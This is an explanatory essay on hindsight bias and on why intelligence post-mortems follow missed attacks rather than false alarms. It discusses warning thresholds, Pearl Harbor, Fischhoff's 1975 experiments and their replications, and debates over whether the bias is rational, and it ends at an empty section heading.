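# Hindsight bias and why intelligence post-mortems follow missed attacks rather than false alarms

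## Warnings, errors and post-mortems

Governments usually hold an inquiry into why nobody warned them of a surprise attack, but let the matter drop when they are warned of an attack that never comes. After Pearl Harbor in 1941 and the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States held large inquiries into what its intelligence agencies had missed. James Dobbins, a former US assistant secretary of state, wrote in the Financial Times' *A Perilous Dialogue of Pessimists* (2004) that decades of exaggerated assessments by Western agencies, including inflated estimates of the Soviet economy, had rarely met comparable scrutiny. He thought the inquiries into Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction might be the first in history to examine a false warning as closely as governments examine a disaster. Garicano and Posner's *Intelligence failures* discusses both a US commission (2004) on the failure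 to prevent the September 11 attacks and another (2005) on the mistaken belief that Saddam Hussein had kept such weapons.

The focus on missed attacks makes post-mortems harder to learn from in two ways. People who know that an attack happened tend to overestimate how foreseeable it was. Psychologists call this hindsight bias and have measured it in many experiments. Reports on missed attacks also leave out the periods when similar evidence was not followed by an attack. Distinguishing these problems requires some terms, mostly for the possible outcomes of an analyst's decision whether to warn.

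### Four results of a decision to warn

An analyst studies the evidence about an adversary during some period, say a week, and either warns of an attack or stays silent. A warning is a hit if an attack follows and a false alarm if none does. Silence is a miss if an attack follows and a correct silence if none does. Nearly every week at an intelligence agency ends in a correct silence.

The numbers below are invented. They describe an agency that watches one adversary for 1,000 periods, 10 of which end in an attack.

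| | Attack | No attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency warns | 3 hits | 23 false alarms | 26 |
| Agency stays silent | 7 misses | 967 correct silences | 974 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The base rate is how often the event occurs across all periods, here 10 in 1,000, or 1%. The warning threshold is the strength of evidence at which an analyst or organisation issues a warning. To see how the two produce the table, suppose the agency reduces each period's evidence to a single score. The scores form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 in quiet periods and on 1.5 before attacks. The agency warns when the score passes 2. About 2.3% of the 990 quiet periods pass this threshold by chance, producing 23 false alarms, and about 31% of the 10 attack periods pass it, producing 3 hits.

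A threshold of 2 makes the agency slow to warn. Lowering it would turn some misses into hits, but it would turn a larger number of correct silences into false alarms, because there are 99 quiet periods for every attack.

Most of this agency's warnings (23 of 26) are false alarms, but they still carry information. An attack follows about 11.5% of warnings, compared with about 0.7% of the periods when the agency gives no warning. Neither a false alarm nor a miss is in itself evidence of bad work, because the two bell curves overlap and no threshold cleanly separates attacks from quiet periods.

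The right threshold for a warning depends on how much harm a missed attack and a false alarm would each do. In *Warning Intelligence* (1987), Cynthia Grabo drew on 30 years as a warning analyst for the US Department of Defense to argue that some dangers call for action even at a low probability. She wrote that if someone had judged in early December 1941 that there was even a 10% chance of a Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, that would probably have been enough to disperse the fleet. If the response would fully prevent the loss, acting at 10% makes sense when a miss would do more than nine times as much harm as a false alarm. Grabo did not conclude that analysts should always report the worst case, because an agency that did so would lose its credibility. She added that mobilising forces is expensive, alarms the public and can provoke the very attack it is meant to deter.

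A false alarm may harm the career of someone who acted on it, even when no formal review follows. *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails*, published in The Cipher Brief, argues that a policymaker who acts on a warning that turns out wrong faces visible, personal consequences, including a reputation for crying wolf, while the consequences of ignoring a correct warning are spread across the whole system.

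Real warnings are messier than the table. Agencies rarely choose between one clear warning and silence. Grabo describes a series of reports and estimates that may or may not grow more definite as a situation develops. In *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, Blum and Paté-Cornell model a choice between alerting a decision-maker now and waiting to learn more while the crisis moves on. The analyst updates prior probabilities, which play the role of the base rate above, as signals arrive. Agencies also usually don't write down their threshold for warning. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, an article from the US Army War College's press, opens with a planning session at which officers spent more than 90 minutes trying to agree on what an unambiguous warning of war would be and, if anything, ended further apart.

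A warning is harder to judge when no attack follows. Grabo recounts that Hitler repeatedly postponed his offensive in Western Europe in the early months of the Second World War, often at the last minute. The warnings that reached the Dutch were valid when their sources gave them, but they looked false once each date passed. When the attack came on May 10, 1940, neither the French nor the Dutch had alerted their forces. A self-negating warning is also correct but looks like a false alarm afterwards, because the response it prompts prevents the attack. Grabo observed that a successful warning can go unnoticed even inside the government, since hardly anyone can prove that a forecast averted a disaster.

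### Signals and noise

The best-known account of why attacks are missed comes from Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962). Wohlstetter asked why the United States was unprepared even though it could read secret Japanese codes and had many indications of danger. Her answer, for which she is still known according to RAND's *Roberta Wohlstetter* (2019), was that the Americans did not see the signals amid the noise. A signal is evidence that points to what the adversary really intends to do. Noise is evidence that is irrelevant or false, or that points convincingly to some other danger. On this account, the problem at Pearl Harbor was more an excess of noise than a shortage of signals.

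In September 1941 Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to report where ships lay inside Pearl Harbor, dividing the harbor into areas. American codebreakers had translated the request by October. Anyone who knows about December 7 reads it as preparation for a bombing raid, but in October 1941 it was one of many Japanese requests for shipping news from a number of ports, at a time when an attack in South-East Asia looked more likely than one on Hawaii.

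Grabo describes the noise analysts face in a crisis, including rumours, "psychics and cranks", and enemy disinformation. Grabo also identifies the hazard of false confirmation, where two reports seem to support each other but come from the same source. Analysts can accept some of the material as fact and discard some as plainly wrong, but they can neither confirm nor refute a large part of it at the time.

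After an attack, investigators know which question the evidence was supposed to answer, so they can go back through the files and pull out every item that bears on it. They set aside the rest, because nobody investigating Pearl Harbor needs the reports that pointed to Thailand. This leaves a short sequence of messages that all point the same way, and no analyst had such a sequence before the attack.

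The invented agency gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. An average attack period scores 1.5, and about 66 of the 990 quiet periods score at least as high. An investigator who reviews only the attack does not see the quiet periods in which the evidence looked at least as alarming.

Baruch Fischhoff, whose doctoral research produced the first experiments on hindsight bias, wrote in *Hindsight bias* that Wohlstetter's book had strongly influenced him. He credits her with showing how the bias led people to blame President Roosevelt and Admiral Kimmel, the naval commander at Pearl Harbor, for missing signals that were buried in noise. He describes his own contribution as devising tasks that separate the bias from what people can genuinely learn by knowing an outcome.

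That separation matters for official reviews because reviewers often know more than the analysts did, so not all of the difference between their conclusions is bias. Grabo argues that post-mortems are more accurate than analyses written at the time partly because they can draw on material that arrived late, had not been translated, or never reached the responsible analyst. Reviewers can legitimately use such material to establish what happened. It is a mistake, however, to assume the analyst had it, or to conclude that the earlier evidence made an attack likely because the attack occurred.

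### Who orders a post-mortem, and what for

A post-mortem is a formal review, by an agency, commission or outside body, of how an organisation performed before an event. Sometimes the organisation's own head orders it. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on October 6, 1973, and by October 19 William Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence, had a staff paper on how to critique the US agencies' response. In his memorandum on the review, Colby (1973) asked for interviews with working-level analysts and managers once the pressure of the crisis eased, and expected a final report to be ready for discussion within a month or so.

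That review was one of a series. Richard Shryock, who headed the staff responsible for them, described the programme in *The Intelligence Community Post-Mortem Program, 1973-1975* (1977). Before it began, he wrote, the offices that produce intelligence had prepared post-mortems irregularly, almost always because senior policymakers or military officers had complained and wanted to know what had gone wrong. Colby likewise adopted the programme in the face of White House criticism, according to *Review of National Intelligence*, a CIA-published account of such efforts, and it lasted only 20 months.

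Holland, in *The Politics of Postmortems*, compared four reviews of the CIA's performance in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The CIA carried out the first two, an interagency board coordinated the third, and the president's advisory board on foreign intelligence conducted the fourth. Although all four had the same facts to work with, Holland found that their key conclusions depended on who wrote them, when, and for whom. He advised readers to treat such inquests with the utmost caution.

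People also want different things from a post-mortem. In *The mother of all post-mortems* (2017), on Sir John Chilcot's British inquiry into the Iraq war, the political scientist Robert Jervis writes that the point of a public inquiry is to lay out the historical record and reach sensible judgements. *The Three Tensions of Investigating Intelligence Failures* (2016) distinguishes inquiries that assign blame from those that look for solutions to lasting problems, and notes that either kind can start at once or years later, and can proceed like a trial or as a collaboration. The choice between blame and solutions affects which mistake an inquiry is likely to make. To blame someone fairly, an inquiry has to judge how foreseeable the attack was, and hindsight bias distorts that judgement. To recommend a reform, it has to know what works across many cases, including those nobody asked it to examine.

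### Two separate distortions

Post-mortems can be distorted in two ways. First, reviewers who know the outcome judge the evidence, and often the people involved, differently from those who don't. Second, if only missed attacks lead to inquiries, the cases are chosen by their outcome, which social scientists call selection on the outcome.

Hindsight bias usually occurs together with outcome bias, which means judging the quality of a decision by a result that nobody knew at the time, and the two are easy to confuse. The Chilcot report on the Iraq war stated at several points that its criticisms did not rest on hindsight. Jervis replied that in a fundamental sense the whole inquiry had to, because widespread agreement that the war was unnecessary and a failure had triggered it. If Saddam had turned out to have active weapons programmes, he argued, few people would have cared, or even noticed,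 that the agencies had expressed too much certainty and exaggerated the reliability of their sources. Outcome bias would have led people to judge the same work less harshly, and there would probably have been no inquiry.

The invented agency can be used to separate hindsight bias from the effect of reviewing only some periods. Suppose it reviewed all 1,000 periods, including the quiet ones, and told the reviewers how each had ended. The sample would be complete, but the reviewers would still tend to find the 10 attacks more foreseeable than they were, and might well think the quiet periods had been easier to predict than they were.

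Now suppose instead that the agency reviewed only its 7 misses, but removed the outcomes from the files, and that the reviewers fairly estimated the chance of attack in each. Hindsight would not bias any single estimate, but the reviewers still could not tell how often the same kind of evidence had appeared in the 990 quiet periods. A troop movement found in all 7 files might be a reliable sign of attack, or it might happen every spring. Better judgement about each file would not settle this, because the missing information is in the files from the quiet periods.

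Even experienced practitioners can generalize from missed attacks alone. Grabo wrote that in probably every warning failure, someone was right but did not get an adequate hearing, and that more often than not the minority has been correct. This is close to true by definition for warning failures, because when the prevailing view was that no attack would come and one did, anyone who was right had been in the minority. It gives little guidance on how much weight dissenters deserve in general. That also depends on how often dissenters raised the alarm and nothing happened, and a collection of missed attacks leaves out those cases.

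## Fischhoff's experiments on hindsight bias and their replications

Fischhoff did his doctoral experiments at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, with support from a research agency of the US Department of Defense, and published them in 1975 as *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*. Historians had already remarked that the past tends to look more inevitable than it was, and Fischhoff quoted several of them, including Wohlstetter on Pearl Harbor. Such remarks are hard to test on a famous event because nearly every reader knows how it ended, so Fischhoff chose events his students had never heard of and told different students different endings, most of them false.

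Fischhoff was looking for a tendency to see a reported outcome as having been relatively inevitable, which he called creeping determinism. Unlike philosophical determinism, the conscious belief that whatever happens has to happen, creeping determinism need not be conscious. In two of his three experiments, he tested whether people could allow for it in their own judgements.

### Experiment 1: the same passage with different endings

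In Experiment 1, students read a passage of about 150 words. One passage, taken from a history book, described the war between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in November 1814. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they were brave and the terrain suited their raids. The British commanders were used to fighting on the plains, and all but one of the commanders had minor defeats. Their troops suffered from heat and cold. A reader who doesn't know the history can't easily tell from this passage who won.

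Fischhoff randomly assigned the students to five groups. One group read only the passage. The other four read it with an extra sentence at the end, which presented one of four outcomes as true: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate without a peace settlement, or a stalemate with one. (The British won.) All the students then divided 100% among the four outcomes according to how probable each had been, given the passage. The table shows the average answers of English-speaking students in Jerusalem, with 20 in each group.

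| Outcome the students were told | British victory | Gurkha victory | Stalemate, no peace settlement | Stalemate, peace settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.8% | 21.3% | 32.3% | 12.3% |
| British victory | 57.2% | 14.3% | 15.3% | 13.4% |
| Gurkha victory | 30.3% | 38.4% | 20.4% | 10.5% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 25.7% | 17.0% | 48.0% | 9.9% |
| Stalemate, peace settlement | 33.0% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 27.0% |

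Students who heard nothing about the outcome put the probability of a British victory at 33.8% and of a Gurkha victory at 21.3%. Those who heard that the British had won put a British victory at 57.2%, and those who heard that the Gurkhas had won put a Gurkha victory at 38.4%. Although these last two groups had read the same facts, the first thought the British had been four times as likely to win as the Gurkhas, while the second thought the Gurkhas had been the likelier winners.

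Fischhoff repeated the procedure with a passage on a near-riot in Atlanta in July 1967 and with two clinical cases from a psychotherapist's writings. He used the Gurkha and Atlanta passages twice each, with different groups of students, for a total of six sub-experiments and 24 reported outcomes. In all 24, students gave an outcome a higher average probability when he had told them it happened. The increases ranged from 3.6 to 23.4 percentage points and averaged 10.8. The largest was for the British victory in the table, and the other three outcomes in the table also rose by more than the average, so this well-known example shows the effect at its strongest.

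Only 2.1% of the students who heard an outcome gave it a probability of 100%, and most thought that things could have gone differently. Someone with this bias can therefore sincerely deny believing that an event was inevitable.

Fischhoff also expressed the increase as a ratio of odds. The odds of an outcome are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. A probability of 33.8% gives odds of 0.338/0.662, or about 0.51, and 57.2% gives odds of about 1.34, so hearing of the British victory multiplied its perceived odds by about 2.6. Across the 24 outcomes this ratio ranged from 1.2 to 3.5 and averaged 1.96. Fischhoff wrote that reporting an outcome approximately doubles its perceived likelihood, which is true of the odds but close to true of the probability only when the probability is small. A ratio of 1.96 raises a probability of 5% to about 9%, 33.8% to 50%, and 80%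 to about 89%.

The ratio tended to be larger for outcomes that the uninformed students had thought unlikely, and Fischhoff concluded that the more unlikely a report is, the greater its impact. This would matter for surprise attacks, which are unlikely, although none of his outcomes had a starting probability below 6.3%. Part of the pattern may be an artefact, because the uninformed group's estimate is part of both numbers he compared. If that group by chance gives an outcome too low a figure, the outcome's starting odds will be too low and its ratio too high.

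Students also rated, on a seven-point scale, how relevant each of the passage's 12 facts had been in determining the outcome. The following average ratings come from a second group, Hebrew-speaking students at the University of the Negev. One fact was that the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who heard no outcome rated it 4.28. Those who heard that the British had won rated it 5.78, presumably because the lesson now seemed to have helped, and those who heard that the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11. The difficulty of finding the enemy in the mountains was rated 4.39 by students who heard no outcome, 5.72 by those who heard of a British victory and 3.72 by those who heard of a Gurkha one.

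Some of the changes are hard to explain. Students who heard that the Gurkhas had won should have found their bravery and the suitable terrain more relevant, but they rated this fact 4.11, against 5.50 from students who heard no outcome. With so few students per group, some of these differences are probably noise. Fischhoff did show statistically that, in every sub-experiment, the reported outcome affected how relevant students found particular facts, though the average relevance of the whole set hardly changed.

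Wohlstetter had described the same effect at Pearl Harbor, where signals became easy to pick out from the noise once people knew what they had pointed to. Her readers could object that the signals really had been clear. That objection is weaker against Fischhoff's experiment, because the students sorted the same 12 facts differently depending on which ending he had given them, and at most one of the endings was true.

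### Experiments 2 and 3: ignoring the outcome

A student who gives an outcome a higher probability after hearing that it happened hasn't necessarily made a mistake. She may think the outcome taught her something about colonial wars, and know that she would have answered differently before hearing it. Experiment 2 tested whether people know that hearing the outcome changed their answers.

Fischhoff gave 80 students at the University of the Negev all four passages, each with one of its outcomes, and asked them to answer as they would have if they had not known what happened. If they had succeeded, their answers would have matched those of the uninformed groups in Experiment 1, but on average they gave the reported outcome a probability 9.2 points higher. In Experiment 1, where Fischhoff had not asked students to ignore the outcome, the gap was 10.8 points, and the difference between the two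 gaps was not statistically significant. The relevance ratings shifted too. Students told to ignore a British victory believed that they would have seen the importance of the officers' new caution even without knowing about the victory.

Students who were told an outcome and tried to ignore it gave it a higher probability than uninformed students did in 13 of the 16 cases. Two of the three exceptions came from the Gurkha passage, where students told of a Gurkha victory gave it 21.7%, slightly less than the 23.5% from uninformed students. Fischhoff could see no reason for this except sampling error. The experiment reused its uninformed groups from Experiment 1, and for the Atlanta passage and one of the clinical cases those students had attended a different university, so some of the gap could come from differences between the classes.

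In Experiment 3, Fischhoff told 94 students that social science students elsewhere in Israel had read the same passages without learning the outcome, and asked them to guess those students' answers. Some of the 94 were told an outcome themselves, and the rest served as the experiment's own uninformed group. Informed students' guesses for the outcome they had heard were 8.7 percentage points higher than uninformed students' guesses, and the effect appeared in 14 of 16 cases. This time, guesses for a Gurkha victory rose from 24.5% among uninformed students to 42.6% among those told of one. One of the two exceptions again came from the Gurkha passage, where students told of a stalemate without a peace settlement guessed 26.6% for it, compared with 29.5% among uninformed students.

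The uninformed guessers gave almost the same figures as students who had answered for themselves, differing by an average of 3.5 points. Fischhoff inferred that people predict what others would think by imagining themselves in the same position. This is a reasonable method, but it fails when someone knows the outcome and can't put it out of mind, because she then assumes that people who don't know it see the evidence as she does.

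Of the three experiments, this one is closest to a post-mortem, in which a reviewer who knows the outcome has to decide what people who didn't know it could have concluded. But the students read 150 words about a war that meant nothing to them and had no reason to try hard, whereas a commission has months and thousands of documents. Evidence on how hindsight affects commissions has to come from other sources.

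### Remembered forecasts of Nixon's trips

Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth tested for the bias in people's memories of their own forecasts in *"I knew it would happen"*, also published in 1975. Early in 1972, just before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union, they asked people to estimate the probability of possible events, such as Nixon meeting Chairman Mao, visiting Lenin's tomb or announcing that the trips had been a success. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they asked the same people to remember their estimates as well as they could, and to say which events they believed had happened.

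According to Fischhoff's summary, people remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they thought had happened, and lower ones to events they thought had not. Unlike the Gurkha experiments, this test used no invented outcomes, and the researchers could compare each remembered probability with the one the same person had given before the trip.

The original forecasts showed that people had been too confident about what would not happen, since too many of the events they had called extremely unlikely or impossible did occur. The remembered forecasts no longer showed this, because people believed that hardly any of the events they remembered calling unlikely had happened. Anyone relying on memory would have concluded that their forecasts of "nearly impossible" were almost always right.

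An analyst who misremembers her forecasts in this way has no reason to change her methods. Fischhoff considered this the main harm of the bias. He argued that people test their rules for understanding the world against what happens, so if they underestimate how often events surprised them, they test those rules very weakly. The bias is also a reason to write forecasts down, since Fischhoff and Beyth could detect the error only because they had the original numbers.

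### Has the finding held up?

Later researchers have found hindsight bias with many other tasks. Blank, Musch and Pohl (2007), in *Hindsight Bias: On Being Wise After the Event*, describe how people who learned the height of the Eiffel Tower remembered their own estimates as closer to it than they had been. In experiments with blurred pictures, people who knew what a picture showed thought they had recognised it earlier than they had. Blank and colleagues counted more than 150 articles and chapters on hindsight, as well as two meta-analyses, published in 1991 and 2004. Roese and Vohs (2012), in their review *Hindsight Bias*, put the number of papers at more than 800, on subjects from medical diagnosis to labour disputes.

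However, a count of papers is weak evidence about how well a particular experiment replicates, and for decades nobody seems to have published a close repetition of the 1975 experiments. In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021) repeated Experiment 2, in which students had to ignore the outcome, with 890 participants. They found an average effect of d = 0.60, where d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of individual answers. If the answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.60 means that the average participant who knew the outcome gave it a higher probability than about 73% of those who didn't.

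This is close to the result of the original Experiment 1, where slightly over 70% of the students who heard an outcome gave it a higher probability than the uninformed group's average. On the same bell-curve assumption, that corresponds to a d of about 0.5. An effect of that size is harder to reconcile with Fischhoff's report that 22 of the 24 increases were statistically significant on their own, because with groups of 20 it should reach significance in only a little over a third of comparisons. The consistent direction of all 24 comparisons is better evidence than the number that reached significance.

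Chen and colleagues also repeated an experiment on judgements about the future from Slovic and Fischhoff (1977), *On the Psychology of Experimental Surprises*. They found a smaller effect of d = 0.40 with 608 participants. In a third study they asked whether people show hindsight bias about the replicability of hindsight bias.

The replication atlas maintained by FORRT, an organisation that promotes open and reproducible research, also lists two failed attempts. Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025) ran a preregistered replication of Experiment 2 with 431 participants in Brazil and found no significant difference between people who knew the outcome and people who did not. An exploratory analysis that pooled all their comparisons gave an effect of d = 0.12. *Hindsight bias in depression* had reported that people with more severe symptoms of depression showed more hindsight bias about bad outcomes,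 so Seda and colleagues also tested for a link with these symptoms, but found none.

The sample was large enough to detect an effect like that of Chen and colleagues. If the 431 participants were divided evenly among one uninformed and four informed groups, each group had about 86 people. A comparison of two such groups would detect a d of 0.60 about 97% of the time, but a d of 0.12 only about 12% of the time. The lack of significant differences is therefore good evidence against a large effect in this sample, but it does little to rule out a small one.

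The interval printed with the pooled estimate of 0.12 runs from 0.07 to 0.37, so it is not centred on the estimate as one would expect. If the lower figure is missing a minus sign, the centre would be 0.15 and the interval would include zero. Either way, its upper end is well below 0.60, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between the two replications. The participants came from different populations, and the Brazilian researchers may have presented the old vignettes differently.

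The atlas lists the other failure as Pinto (2024), which may not be independent of the study by Seda and colleagues. Both were attempts to replicate Fischhoff (1975) with an extension on depressive symptoms. The result that the atlas quotes for Pinto is almost word for word a sentence in Seda and colleagues' abstract, and both mistakenly give "p < 0.05" for a difference that was not significant. Seda and colleagues also wrote that Fischhoff's study had only one published replication. Most likely, the two entries describe one project or two stages of one. If so, the direct replications of Experiment 2 would be one success with 890 people and one failure with 431, rather than one success and two failures.

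The size of the bias in Fischhoff's own procedure is therefore less certain than the procedure's fame suggests. Studies of remembered forecasts and estimates test hindsight bias in a different way, so the evidence that it exists doesn't depend on that procedure. But an outside reviewer reads about other people's evidence already knowing the outcome, as the students did with the Gurkha passage, rather than remembering her own forecast. The two recent replications tested that setting and disagree.

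### Memory, inevitability and foreseeability

Roese and Vohs call the two kinds of study the memory design and the hypothetical design. In the memory design, people give a judgement before the event and try to recall it afterwards, as with Nixon's trips. In the hypothetical design, some people learn the outcome and others don't, and those who learn it have to answer as if they hadn't. For a long time researchers assumed that both designs measured the same thing. Roese and Vohs instead distinguish three kinds of hindsight bias, which they treat as levels that each build on the one before.

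Memory distortion is misremembering an earlier judgement ("I said it would happen"), as when an analyst who wrote that the chance of an attack was 10% later remembers having written 30%. Inevitability is a belief about the world ("It had to happen"), such as a reviewer's belief that by early December 1941 an attack on Pearl Harbor was bound to come. Foreseeability is a belief about one's own abilities ("I knew it would happen"), such as a reviewer's belief that she would have predicted the attack from the evidence the analyst had.

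A person can show one of these biases without the others. Someone might think that an economic crash was bound to happen but that nobody could have predicted it, because the causes were hidden. Roese and Vohs cite experiments by Nestler and colleagues in which different factors affected the three kinds of bias, but they call the evidence for this three-way division sparse. The distinction is still useful for reading a post-mortem, because a finding that an attack was very likely does not show that the analysts should have foreseen it. That also depends on what they knew.

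### Why people do it

Fischhoff thought the simplest explanation was assimilation. When people learn how something ended, they immediately combine the ending with everything else they know about it to make a coherent whole, and facts that fit the ending come to seem more important. This happens so naturally that people don't notice the change. That would explain why the students in Experiments 2 and 3 couldn't undo it, since they no longer had an unaltered earlier opinion to go back to.

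Fischhoff offered other explanations. People may reason backwards from the outcome and so miss the points at which events could have taken another course. He compared this to solving a maze from the exit, which hides the wrong turnings that someone starting at the entrance could take. People may also start from a probability of 100%, because the event happened, and adjust downwards too little.

Later experiments support the idea that an outcome changes which facts people retrieve. Roese and Vohs describe a study by Carli (1999) in which participants read about a romantic encounter that ended in rape in only some versions. A week later, those who had read of the rape misremembered details of the encounter in ways that fitted it. In a study by Louie (2005), people learned that a company's shares had risen or fallen, and their thoughts about the company mostly agreed with the result they had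 heard.

Roese and Vohs give a larger role to sensemaking, the construction of a causal explanation. Outcomes with a straightforward explanation produce more hindsight bias than ambiguous ones, and a good story produces more than a poor one. Surprise can increase the bias, but only if people find an explanation that resolves the surprise. Roese and Vohs also draw on the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who observed that people can imagine many causes leading to many possible futures, but that once an event has happened, they look for the causes of that one event and forget how often the same causes lead to a different outcome or to none.

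Motives also contribute to hindsight bias. People like to feel that the world is orderly and to avoid blame, and Fischhoff noted that it is flattering to believe one would have known all along. But these motives can hardly explain the 1975 results on their own, because his students had no stake in a war in Nepal. Blank and colleagues concluded in 2007 that no single theory covered all the findings, probably because several processes are at work. They regarded the social and motivational explanations as supplements to the cognitive ones.

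### Error or learning?

Critics object to the word "bias" because people ought to change their minds when they learn how something turned out. Fischhoff raised this point himself. He imagined a judge who has seen four wars just like the one in Nepal, two of which the Gurkhas won. On hearing that they have won a fifth, she may properly raise her estimate of their chances above 50% and revise her view of which facts matter. Since nobody can say what the right probability was for a single historical event, Experiment 1 on its own can't show that the students were wrong to raise theirs. Experiments 2 and 3 are better evidence of error because students were asked what people would have thought without knowing the outcome, and their answers could be checked against the estimates of students who hadn't been told it.

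Roese and Vohs argue that it is sensible to use knowledge of an outcome to decide what to do next, but that it can be an error to use it to judge the skill of someone who didn't have it. A doctor should treat a patient on the basis of the latest X-ray, but it is unreasonable to blame an earlier doctor for missing what only that X-ray revealed.

Recent work on numerical estimates suggests that the same process causes hindsight bias and improves people's later estimates. Groß, Kreis and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Updating in Real-World Estimation*, asked people to estimate the populations of countries, showed them true values, and then asked them to recall their original estimates and make new ones. Kreis (2025) explains the logic of the two experiments in the dissertation *On the Factors Shaping Numerical Real-World Estimation*. In the first, people's recalled estimates moved towards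 the truth, which is hindsight bias. Their estimates for countries they had not seen before also improved, which suggests that they had learned something about populations in general from the true values.

The second experiment varied the information that people received between estimating and recalling. One group saw the true populations of the countries they had estimated, and another saw the true populations of different countries. A third group saw the true populations of their own countries but believed the numbers were movie budgets. A control group received no relevant information. Kreis, Pachur and Groß (2021) presented a poster on an experiment of this design with 292 participants. They measured each error as |log₁₀(estimate) − log₁₀(true value)|, so that being wrong by a factor of two counts equally for a small country and a large one. Someone who estimates Spain's population at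 60 million, when it is about 48 million, has an error of about 0.10.

People who saw the populations of other countries showed hindsight bias about their own estimates, even though they had never learned the answers. People who saw the right answers labelled as movie budgets showed none, although they had seen the same numbers as the group that did show the bias. This counts against the idea that seeing a number recently is enough to shift memory towards it. The bias apparently requires information that people can use as knowledge about the subject.

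In *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating*, Kreis, Hermann and colleagues (2025) repeated this second experiment with 300 people, using a more familiar subject, the sugar content of foods, and replacing the movie budgets with the longitudes of European cities. The main results were the same. But in both experiments, the recalled estimates moved less towards the truth than the new estimates did. If people had only been making a fresh estimate and calling it a memory, the two should have moved equally. Kreis suggests that recall also involves something else, such as reflecting on how accurate the original estimates had probably been.

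These researchers conclude that hindsight bias comes from adaptive learning, and that this challenges the older view of it as a cognitive error. The experiments support the first claim better than the second. Better knowledge of sugar content is useful, but a person who said 35 grams and now remembers saying 20 is still wrong about what she said. An inquiry into what analysts believed before an attack has to deal with such errors, even if the process that causes them is useful. The studies also concern people's memories of their own estimates of quantities, and don't directly test judgements about how likely an event seemed to someone else.

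In *Hindsight Bias Is Not a Bias*, the philosopher Brian Hedden argues, more radically, that it is often fully rational to raise one's estimate of how strongly the earlier evidence supported an outcome after learning that the outcome occurred. Let H be the event and ES the degree, from 0 to 1, to which the evidence available beforehand supported H. Someone who doesn't know ES exactly will have a best estimate of it. Hedden counts a person as showing hindsight bias if her best estimate of ES is higher given H than it was before she knew whether H occurred.

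Hedden gives two reasons why people who know the outcome should give a higher estimate of how likely the earlier evidence made it. First, a reviewer rarely has all the evidence that people had at the time. A railway worker has years of first-hand observation that no briefing can convey, and a derailment is some sign that this unseen evidence pointed towards one. Second, even a reviewer with all the evidence can be unsure how to weigh it. Hedden imagines someone who can't remember a step in a statistical formula. One version of the calculation gives a person exposed to a chemical a 99.9% chance of cancer, and the other gives 0.1%. If the person then gets cancer, the first version was probably the right one.

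A simple calculation shows how large a shift this kind of reasoning can justify. Suppose a forecaster has lost her notes and remembers only that she gave an event either 40% or 60%. She thinks each is equally likely, so her best guess is 50%. Suppose also that her forecasts are well calibrated, meaning that events she gives 60% happen 60% of the time. If the event happens, the odds are 60 to 40 that her forecast was the higher one, and her best guess should rise to 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 40%, or 52%. In general, if her best guess is m and her uncertainty about the forecast has variance s², learning that the event happened should raise her guess by s²/m. Her guess should hardly move if she is nearly sure what the forecast was, but should rise by 18 points if 20% and 80% seem equally likely.

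The same formula gives a rough check on Experiment 3, in which students guessed what uninformed students had said. In the four sub-experiments whose figures Fischhoff printed, the uninformed groups' average estimates for the 16 outcomes have a mean of 25% and a standard deviation of about 10 points. A student who knew only these figures could justifiably raise her guess by about 4 points on learning that an outcome had happened. Fischhoff's students raised theirs by 8.7 points, even though they had read the passage, which should have left them less uncertain. The comparison isn't conclusive, because a student who expected opinions to vary much more widely could defend a bigger shift. It suggests that reasonable inference could explain some of the effect, but probably less than half.

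Outside academic philosophy, the online essay *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias* also makes the rationalist case, arguing that anyone who trusts their own judgement but is unsure exactly what they think should show the bias. A reader objected that later news can't change the probability someone gave an event in the past. This is true, but it doesn't refute the argument, because a person's estimate of that probability can reasonably change if she has forgotten it or never knew it. The objection is much stronger when there is a written record. If analysts recorded a 10% probability before an attack, no later event is evidence that they gave a higher one.

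Hedden concedes that his defence is partial, because people may shift further than the evidence warrants, or for bad reasons such as protecting their self-esteem. His argument also assumes that evidence usually points towards the truth. He notes that it would fail if a demon were systematically planting misleading evidence, because learning that an event had happened should then make one think that the evidence for it had been weaker. A government preparing a surprise attack tries to do something similar when it conceals its preparations and spreads disinformation.

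Hedden's argument justifies a smaller shift in a reviewer's estimate of the evidence when people investigate an attack because nobody warned of it. In the invented agency described earlier, the evidence has an average score of 0 in an ordinary quiet week and 1.5 before an attack. A reviewer who learns that there was an attack therefore has good reason to think the evidence was stronger than in a quiet week. But the agency misses only the attacks that score below 2, and these average about 1.0, so she should lower her estimate again when she learns that the agency missed the attack.

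In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff writes that hindsight bias arises when people do not realise how extensively an event has changed their perception of the world. On this account, people can reasonably change their views after an event, and their mistake is to be unaware of how much they have done so. He regards this as a form of overconfidence, since people who underestimate what an event taught them also underestimate how much they still have to learn. He reports that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, though helping them reconstruct how things looked at the time might do some good.

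## How hindsight enters an official inquiry

In 1978 the CIA's internal journal published an article by Richards Heuer on what Fischhoff's experiments meant for people who evaluate intelligence. It later became a chapter of Heuer (1999), *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*. Heuer argued that hindsight distorts these evaluations in three ways. Analysts overestimate how accurate their past judgements were. Policymakers who read intelligence reports underestimate how much they learned from them. Overseers, meaning anyone who conducts a post-mortem on a well-known failure, overestimate how foreseeable events were. He concluded that analysts' judgements are worse than analysts think but better than other people believe.

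In an official inquiry, overseers take evidence from analysts and policymakers. They choose documents, decide which ones mattered, work out what people believed at the time, judge whether those people acted reasonably, and write the report. Knowing the outcome can affect each of these steps.

### Choosing and ranking the documents

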